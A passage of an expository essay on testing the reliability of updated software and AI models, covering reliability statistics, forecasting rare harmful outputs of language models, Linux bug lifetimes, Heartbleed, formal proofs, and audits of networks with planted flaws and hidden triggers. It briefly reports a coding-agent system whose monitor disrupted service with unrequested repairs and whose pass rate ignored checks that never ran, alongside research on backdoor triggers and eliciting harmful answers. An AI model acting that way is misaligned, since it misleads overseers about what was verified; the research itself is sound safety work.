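All these figures assume that the probability of failure per input is constant. If it varies over a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, by putting the system into a state it could be in at that point and feeding it random inputs. Butler and Finelli conclude that such a system needs even more testing than one with a constant failure rate. Testers can restart an ordinary program and repeat the mission, but a self-modifying system may never return to an earlier state. Copies with different users also develop into different systems,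 so running 10,000 copies is no longer the same as testing one system 10,000 times.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Testers usually fix the faults they find, and it seems wasteful to ignore what they learned from earlier versions. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to estimate how reliable the latest corrected version is.

Butler and Finelli applied a simple model of this kind to a program from an earlier experiment. With one bug removed, the program failed on 98 percent of its inputs, and with six removed it failed on 0.08 percent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the 10^-9 target once 23 bugs had been removed. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

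Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at a much more modest level of reliability. They used test data from a command-and-control system, whose developers fixed faults as failures occurred:

| Failures so far | Total time on test | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, though Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the pattern consistently in their own work. The pattern probably arises because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Testing tends to find the frequent ones first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data on some large systems,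 about a third of the faults each showed up only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Most of these models assume that every fix works, or at least that bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can assume this about safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. A program that failed once in ten years could fail every day after a bad fix. They see only one way to regain confidence, which is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

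They also calculate how much such a run is worth. Suppose the observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failures, the probability that the program will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion more, testers would need to have already seen a billion. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the program, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. In one example, testers who run a program for 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million hours without a failure essentially have to believe before the test begins that it will run that long.

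### What carries over to the next version

The strictest policy is to discard all evidence about earlier versions. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, comes close to this by accepting past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes this requirement and finds it too strict, since small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically and a good record is still relevant. However, it is difficult to say how relevant the record is.

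Discarding earlier test results is not always cautious. Suppose the reactor software fails during its test of 4,603 emergencies, the developers fix it, and the regulator gives it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system that may retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. A system that fails on one emergency in 1,000 has about a 1 in 100 chance of passing each time. A developer who released 1,750 versions a year, all failing at that rate, would expect more than a dozen to pass by luck.

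Littlewood and Wright therefore make the length of the next test depend on when the software failed. If it fails on the first emergency, it must next handle 6,634 in a row. If it fails on the 1,000th, it must handle 5,635. If it fails on the last emergency of the first test, it must handle only 2,033, because the emergencies it handled before failing still count. They prefer a stricter rule, based on how likely the system is to survive a given number of future emergencies. Under that rule, every test after a failure is longer than the one before.

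These rules treat the fix as if it made no difference. This is cautious if the fix removed the fault, but too optimistic if it made things worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model is not conservative enough in this respect, but they expect a better one to be hard to build and do not attempt it.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this possibility more directly. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities that agrees with them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new version that its developers believe to be better than the old one. In one example, the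 assessor is 99 percent sure that the old version failed on less than one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that the new version fails on its next demand is then at most:

| Clean tests of the new version | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

The old evidence helps most when the new version has had little testing. After ten clean tests, an assessor who started with no opinion would put the failure probability at about 0.08, which is 16 times the figure in the table. But the table's figure can never fall below 0.001, the limit the assessor claimed for the old version, however many tests the new version passes. After 10,000 clean tests, an assessor would get a lower figure by starting with no opinion, though that is also an assumption, and a less pessimistic one.

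The floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old version had no faults. If that confidence is 50 percent, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.000037. Such confidence could be reasonable for a short program with a proof of correctness. It seems hard to justify for a large neural network, because nobody can write down everything the network should do.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the probabilities worked out for the old version as the starting point for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be no worse, because an improvement may turn a fault that testing would quickly expose into a rarer one that testing will probably miss. A clean test is then weaker evidence than it would have been for the old version.

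Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has done well in one city and is about to move to another. The same mathematics covers a change of software. The company wants 95 percent confidence that the car will have fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of human drivers. By the rule of three, this takes 300 million miles without a fatal accident. If the company is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that, 75.5 million are enough. Fatality-free miles in the old city can reduce the number still needed in the new one, sometimes to zero, if the company is confident enough that the move did not make the car less safe. But when the old record becomes extremely long, the number of miles needed in the new city rises again, because a nearly perfect record in the old city does not rule out a bad one in the new city, and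 the conservative method has to allow for that.

The amount of testing needed after a change therefore depends on how sure one can be that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests of the same software version. It says data from earlier versions is probably unusable for learned components because nobody can explain how the models work.

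Developers can also limit harm while they gather evidence by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on doing this with self-driving cars. The operator starts with a small deployment and expands it only as failure-free driving raises a conservative estimate of future safety. But if each stage takes months and the software changes every week, the operator still needs an argument that evidence from earlier versions applies to the current one.

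### A model that changes every two hours

Suppose testers put 10 million queries to a chatbot and see no critical failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 10 million queries, so up to 300 critical failures remain possible in the next billion. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day and would reach a billion in two and a half days. Lowering that bound from 300 failures to 3 would take a billion test queries without a critical failure, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

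Updates make it much harder to show that a failure is rare. Tab's developers took up to two hours to release a new version and collect data on it, and in two hours the model serves about 33 million requests. If a perfect oracle checked all of them and found no critical failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 9 in 100 million, which at Tab's volume still allows 36 failures a day. If the model stayed frozen for a year with the same clean record, its 146 billion requests would bring the limit down to 2 in 100 billion. But if every update voids the earlier evidence, the limit at the end of the year is the same as after the first two hours, more than 4,000 times weaker than for the frozen model.

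The year's record still puts an upper limit on the average failure rate of all the versions that ran, because a clean year would have been very unlikely if they had failed often on average. It is weak evidence about the next version, unless there is reason to think that the next update will resemble the earlier ones.

One could treat each update as a test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how likely a development method is to succeed the next time if it has succeeded all n times so far. Starting from no prior opinion, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Composer's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If none of them introduced a critical bug, the chance that the next one will is about 1 in 1,750, but the chance that the next 1,750 are all safe is only about 50 percent. Both estimates assume that the developers know all the earlier updates were safe, and that the updating process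 itself has not changed.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. A language model provides more information, because it chooses its words at random according to probabilities that developers can measure. A query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more queries.

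For each query with elicitation probability p, they calculate a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line and extend it. Suppose the score rises by half a point each time queries become ten times rarer:

| One query in | Score | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | 2 in a billion |
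| 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1 | 7 in 100 |

A test with 1,000 queries would probably produce no dangerous answers, but the line predicts that the worst query among 100,000 will get a dangerous answer 7 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten is not a guarantee, but it is still useful for deciding whether to delay a release.

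The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. The first assumption held in the experiment because one model generated all the queries from the same prompt. It can fail in deployment, because users change their habits over time and attackers look for queries the test left out.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the different problem of measuring a very small elicitation probability. Asking each request once is not enough to measure it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

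Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be that harmful answer. Each counts as one thousandth of an answer, so together they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely have contained no harmful answer. In the researchers' experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

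That saving is useful for a model that needs testing after every update, but the method requires access to the weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. It also estimates the risk only for the queries on the testers' list, and small changes in wording can change that risk greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the chance to 19 percent.

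Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from queries outside the test set, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had randomly split a collection of rewordings into a test set and a deployment set, so most deployment queries probably closely resembled queries in the test set. Their forecast, like that of Jones and colleagues, assumes that both sets come from the same distribution.

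A forecast can still fail if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind that turns up once in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. If ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can predict what will happen when the rare kind appears.

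They tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is hardly a critical failure, and all the prompts came from one dataset. Still, underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is.

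They address this by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst cases in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. This training can also make failures more predictable by making them more frequent. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard improved the forecasts but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise the risk of failure on a prompt.

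With this safeguard, the squared forecast error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, and the risk of a leak also fell sharply. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum no longer need to assume that the line is straight or that a small test contains every dangerous kind of prompt. They do need the training collection to contain the rare kinds that will matter later, and they tested the trained models only on new examples of kinds seen in training. A type of attack that nobody has thought of could still produce far more failures than forecast. The training also makes failures predictable only for one particular set of weights, so a later update could undo it. Developers would have to check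 the forecasts again after an update and perhaps repeat the training.

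## How long faults hide in conventional software, and how often fixes fail

Even in conventional software, some faults stay hidden for decades and a considerable share of fixes are faulty. Conditions there are easier than in self-modifying systems, because the code stays the same between releases and programmers can read it line by line. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind most servers and all Android phones, have also kept a detailed public record of their changes since 2005.

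### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

To explain the diminishing returns of debugging, Littlewood and Strigini used very rare faults that Edward Adams of IBM had analysed in 1984. About a third of the faults that customers had met in IBM's software each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Customers still met them because many used the same programs, and ten thousand copies would together meet such a fault about twice a year. A small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures, as Fenton and Neil (1999) note in *Software metrics*.

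Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes before a fault had caused them any trouble. The risk is that the fix contains a new fault. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a programmer's blog, quotes an estimate by the software consultant Capers Jones that this happens in roughly 7 percent of repairs, and in more than 20 percent for some very complex, badly structured programs. Take a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years, and a fix with a 7 percent chance of adding a new fault. The fix reduces the expected number of failures only if

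0.07 × (yearly failures from the new fault) < 1/5,000,

which means that the new fault must cause less than one failure in 350 years. If it caused one a year, the fix would on average produce 350 times as many failures as it prevented. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early in a product's life. With most faults that turned up later, the typical customer did better to wait until one caused a problem.

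This reasoning treats all failures as equally bad, so it doesn't apply to critical bugs. If a million medical devices have a fault that makes each one fail on average once in 5,000 years, there will be about 200 failures a year, and some may kill people. An attacker who knows about a vulnerability (a fault that can be used to break into a system) can also supply the triggering input at any time, so it matters little how rarely the fault causes failures in normal use.

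The number of faults found so far can be a badly misleading guide to how many remain. In a large commercial system that Fenton and Neil describe, divided into hundreds of modules, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. The testers may have worked harder on those modules, but there were no data on testing effort to confirm this.

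### Two decades in the Linux kernel

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a tag that identifies the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and the changes that introduced the bugs. Half of the bugs lasted less than 0.7 years, but the average was 2.1 years because 13.5 percent survived for more than five years and 4.2 percent for more than ten. The oldest, in code for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years. Race conditions, which cause a failure only when two operations overlap in a particular way, took 5.1 years on average to find. The records cover bugs of every severity, and only 158 carry an identifier from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

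Vulnerabilities seem to last longer than ordinary bugs. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that a vulnerability has about the same chance of discovery each year, however long it has been there. With an average lifetime of four years, 8 percent of vulnerabilities would remain after ten years, compared with 24 percent at OpenSSL's average of seven.

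The kernel data can't show whether people are getting faster at finding bugs. Qu reports that developers found none of the known bugs from 2010 within a year, compared with 54 percent of those from 2018 and 69 percent of those from 2022, and calls this real progress. However, *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) reports that the tags behind this data were logged only from 2013, so a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would hardly ever appear. The 69 percent for 2022 also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. There are 11,090 known bugs from that year, and if another 3,000 turn up later, the share found within a year will fall to 54 percent, the same as for 2018.

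Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities developers fixed got older over the years, as did the code in general. They found no significant drop in the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after projects adopted fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of random inputs. Qu, however, thinks fuzzers probably did speed up discovery in the kernel. Neither analysis can count undiscovered faults, so all these lifetimes describe only the bugs that somebody found.

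### Heartbleed

OpenSSL's best-known vulnerability dates from the end of 2011, when a developer added a feature called the heartbeat. One computer sends a short message, and the other repeats it to show that the connection still works. The message includes its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. Anyone could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that byte followed by thousands of others from the server's memory. These could include passwords and the secret keys that protected the server's traffic.

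The OpenSSL feature that contained the Heartbleed bug reached users in March 2012. A researcher at Google and engineers at the security company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and the OpenSSL project announced it on 7 April 2014. That was a little over two years after the feature's release, a shorter delay than usual for OpenSSL bugs.

Ordinary testing had little chance of exposing the bug. The server replied correctly to every message that stated its true length, and a false length did not crash it. A tester would have needed both to send a message with a false length and to check whether the reply was too long. The fix took only a few lines of code, which discard any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. But server operators still had to install it and replace keys that might have leaked. Most couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen their keys, because an attack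 left no trace in normal logs.

### Fixes that need fixing

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. Between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of the fixes were wrong and had affected users. These are minimum figures, since some bad fixes had presumably not been discovered. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, almost half of the wrong fixes had serious consequences.

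Bugs in concurrent code, where several operations run at once, were the hardest to repair, with 39 percent of fixes wrong. Unfamiliarity with the code also seems to matter, since in 27 percent of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files.

One of the oldest bugs in Qu's collection was introduced by a fix for another bug. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using each network connection record, and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, by removing a step that lowered this count. The count could then go up twice but down only once, in which case the memory was never freed. Eventually the kernel could hang while shutting down part of its networking. Running one particular test in a loop reproduced the fault in about 20 minutes,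 and nobody fixed it until August 2025.

Other fixes solve only part of the problem. In January 2024 a kernel developer noticed that the lengths of some data fields were not being checked. The developer had not managed to crash the system by exploiting this, but added a check as a precaution. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check.

Sometimes a later change undoes a good repair. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a kernel vulnerability from 2015 that a developer removed about a year later while tidying the code, apparently without recognising it as a security problem. A new feature brought it back six months later. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examine sequences in which the fix for one regression causes the next.

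Even so, error rates like these don't prevent progress. Suppose that a fraction q of all fixes are wrong, each wrong fix leaves one bug to repair, and developers eventually notice it. Each original bug then takes an average of

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

fixes. With q at 24.4 percent, a thousand bugs take about 1,320 fixes. The process comes to an end as long as the average fix leaves less than one new bug behind. If it leaves exactly one, the total never falls, however hard people work.

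For critical bugs it also matters how much harm a bad change does before anyone corrects it. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Littlewood (1996) writes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that attempted fixes commonly introduce new faults, but that catastrophic failures due to software had been surprisingly rare. Failed fixes can be common while catastrophes are rare because most faults aren't critical and many systems have other safeguards.

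### When finding bugs becomes cheap

Until recently, skilled people had to spend a long time looking for each obscure vulnerability, but AI has quickly changed this. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that were already in the programs, and produced patches for 11.

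In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had existed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities.

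The 1 percent figure dates from shortly after the discoveries, so it partly reflects how little time maintainers had had. A well-staffed project can work through such a list quickly. Later that month, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the same model had found. Many other open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who must confirm each report, write a fix, and check that it breaks nothing else. For them, the main limit is probably now repairing bugs rather than finding them. Users must then install the fix, and until they do, attackers can use the published fix to locate the vulnerability.

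Another approach is to catch bugs before they enter the code. Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to recognise kernel changes that introduce bugs. On changes from 2024, it flagged 92.2 percent of the harmful ones and 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. Qu reports that 98.7 percent of the flagged changes were harmful, but these figures imply that about half of all the changes in the test were harmful. If only one change in 15 introduced a bug, about 85 percent of the flagged changes would be harmful, which is still useful. The model can learn only from bugs that people have already found, and Qu says it can't catch logic errors that leave no visible sign in the code.

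AI can also write fixes, but someone still has to check them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no training in software engineering. Other agents reviewed the code, and automated checks monitored the system in use. One monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report's pass rate included only the checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran could not lower it. The operator learned to recreate failures deliberately to see whether the corresponding tests would catch them. This single case gives no error rate to compare with that of Yin and colleagues, but it shows that automated repair can do damage even when there is no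 fault.

If AI finds and fixes bugs faster than programmers add them, the number of latent faults should fall. In a program that nobody changes, it could in principle reach zero. But Linux keeps changing. The known bugs from 2022 alone amount to about 30 a day, so developers have to find and correctly fix more than that each day to reduce the total. AI also lets people write new code faster, which may add bugs at a higher rate.

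### Two programs with proofs

Formal verification has removed whole classes of bug from a few conventional programs. The C code of the seL4 kernel, for example, has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The proof rules out several common kinds of fault in the kernel, including reads and writes outside the intended memory. Testing had found 16 defects before the proof was complete, and verification uncovered another 144 in the C code.

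The other is CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer. Its proof establishes that the translated program behaves as the original did. Donaldson recounts that Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers, had found hundreds of bugs in the two leading open-source compilers. Csmith's developers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They found some errors in the unproved parts, but no wrong translations by the proved parts.

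These results took an unusual amount of work for such small programs:

| Program | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Proof lines per program line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 |
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 |

The seL4 team put the total effort for the proof at about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. That comes to fewer than two lines of C verified per working day. At seL4's ratio of about 19 lines of proof per line of code, the Linux kernel, with some 40 million lines, would need about 760 million lines of proof. Donaldson cites evidence that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so the real number could be much higher.

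The proofs also depend on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. It did not cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes. A proof checker will also accept a proof that a program follows its specification even if the specification is wrong. Donaldson therefore recommends reviewing and testing specifications with particular care when AI writes the proofs.

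Proofs also take work to keep up to date. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that real programs change too often for verification to be practical, and that verifying a modified program might be as hard as verifying the original. The problem persists in newer tools that search for proofs automatically. Amazon's cloud division has reported that verified code sometimes fails verification after a small, apparently unrelated edit. These false alarms are safe, but they delay releases. Donaldson thinks the 1979 objection would be much weaker if AI could repair proofs as fast as programmers change the code, and sees growing evidence that language models are good at this.

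Engineers can also reduce the amount of code that needs a proof. Littlewood suggests confining safety-critical functions to a small, tightly controlled part of the system, simple enough for people to argue that it is completely correct. The remaining code can then be large, change often and contain many faults, provided that none of those faults can interfere with the protected part.

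## Experiments on finding faults in learning systems

Records of faults in conventional software include only those that somebody eventually found, so they can't show what share of all faults people find. To measure that share in an experiment, researchers put a fault into a system on purpose, hide it from an auditor (a person or program that looks for faults), and count how often the auditor finds it.

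### Why networks have no code coverage

Testers of conventional software can also measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. Tests can't have exposed a fault in a line that none of them has run, so testers know to look there next. But high coverage doesn't prove that a program is free of faults, because faulty lines can run without causing a failure, as those in OpenSSL did for every ordinary heartbeat message.

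A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test runs practically all of its code. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which introduced an automatic testing tool for networks, warned that conventional coverage methods do not transfer directly. Researchers have measured the activity of neurons instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If a picture of a car activates five of eight neurons, coverage is 62.5 percent, and the tester should look for pictures that activate the other three.

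The two-neuron dosing network from the discussion of proofs shows that tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a critical bug. After retraining multiplied the plus neuron's contribution by 1.6, the network's dose can exceed the limit of 1.5. Tests with sensor values of −0.5 and 0.5 activate one neuron each and give doses of 0.5 and 0.8. Both tests pass and neuron coverage is 100 percent, but the network gives an overdose for every sensor value above 0.9375. Later measures divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. With ten sections, the tester would also need a sensor value between 0.9 and 1, but 0.92 would be enough, and it gives a permissible dose of 1.47.

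Experiments on larger networks were also discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title, where robustness means a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended an earlier experiment, using nine networks. They retrained networks on test pictures that had raised coverage and on pictures that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the results. Methods that ignored coverage and calculated which pixel changes would most increase the network's error exposed more failures than coverage-guided methods did. Researchers have continued to refine coverage measures, for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model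 in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). But as long as nobody can measure how thoroughly testers have searched a network, the best check on their methods is whether those methods find planted faults.

### Planted faults in small clinical networks

An experiment on finding faults needs healthy systems as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by calling everything faulty. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, used both. They trained small networks, with 433 parameters each, to screen requests for head and neck radiotherapy. Each request consists of eight numbers, such as the minimum dose for the tumour and the maximum dose for the spinal cord. Under a written protocol, a request that breaks any of four rules should go to a physicist instead of straight to automated planning. One rule catches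 requests for a lower spinal-cord dose than the patient's anatomy allows.

The researchers planted the flaws through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule was never the only rule broken in a training example. For example, every request that broke the rule about the jawbone also broke the rule about the maximum tumour dose. The network could therefore get every training example right without learning the jawbone rule, and it would also pass any test drawn from the same data. Three networks learned an outdated threshold for the spinal cord. Three more had a hidden trigger, a rare condition that switches on the faulty behaviour. They learned to approve a certain kind of bad request if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

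The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. It received the protocol and a network's weights as lists of numbers, and it could not run the network or any other code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation, and write corrected weights. For comparison, the same model tested some of the networks without seeing their weights, using up to 150 requests that it designed. Nusrat and Nusrat also ran the networks on about 400,000 requests and compared every decision with the protocol.

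| Planted flaw | Found by reading the weights | Found with up to 150 requests | Found by testing against the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule missing | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude diagnosed 16 of the 18 flawed networks by reading their weights, but it did much worse on the five healthy ones. It cleared two without pressure and a third only tentatively, after exceeding its time limit. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical use, since an auditor can't clear a system for use unless it can reliably say that nothing is wrong. They add that technical interruptions especially disrupted the audits of healthy networks, so Claude might do better under other conditions.

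The successful diagnoses were also easier than they may seem. A missing rule left unusually weak weights on the inputs it should have used, and a simple search for such weights identified every missing rule. Another calculation found the shifted thresholds. However, Nusrat and Nusrat chose these calculations knowing the types of flaw, which Claude did not know. Neither calculation could find the triggers, and Nusrat and Nusrat cite theoretical work showing that it is possible to build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

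Testing against the protocol found every flaw and took less than half a second for all 21 networks in the main experiment. The healthy networks made at most three errors each, and the flawed ones made at least 354. The testing worked so well because the protocol was precise enough to turn into code, which served as a perfect test oracle. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that a few lines of code could therefore screen the requests without any network. People mostly need networks for tasks where nobody can write such code.

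The triggers were also fairly common, causing errors in about one in 1,000 test requests. At that rate, 3,000 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing an error, while 150 would have only a 14 percent chance. Even the 400,000 tests would probably have missed a much rarer trigger.

Claude repaired all 16 flaws it found. The median repair changed three parameters, and 14 of the repairs turned no correct decision into a wrong one in about 420,000 test requests. The other two made 2 and 18 correct decisions wrong. But some repairs used extremely large weights, which caused errors when Nusrat and Nusrat ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that often makes networks faster. Two of the 16 repaired networks then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist, and a third got only 78.5 percent of decisions right. Retraining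 on correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 networks, including those with triggers, in about three seconds each, though it changed nearly every parameter.

Claude also found and repaired missing rules in four networks, though these were still tiny, with at most 4,801 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an experiment in which another language model received the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter model and failed to identify which copy had learned to agree with its user.

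### Alarms about healthy models

An auditor that can only query a model has a similar difficulty with models that have no faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict patient outcomes. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies understated the odds of a bad outcome by a factor of 2.7 for a subgroup of patients defined by features such as age and blood pressure. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could request unlimited predictions but could not see inside the models.

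GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It found the same 23 of the 24 flaws each time, missing only a reversed risk factor with an unusually small effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They wrote it knowing which three types of flaw to look for, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same three types, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find flaws of an unexpected type.

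GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, such as a slight jump in risk at a certain age, while 164 described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of healthy models. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. That order is useful when a model has a flaw, but in 11 of the audits of healthy models, the researchers could not find the first problem listed.

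This matters more for a system that changes often, because most of its updates are presumably harmless. Suppose one update in 100 contains a serious flaw, and an auditor flags 96 percent of flawed versions but also about seven in eight healthy ones, roughly as in this experiment. Over the 1,750 updates that Composer might receive in a year, the auditor would flag about 17 flawed versions and about 1,500 healthy ones. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem on the model before a person reads it. That is possible if the auditor states problems precisely enough, for example as a jump of a certain size at a certain age.

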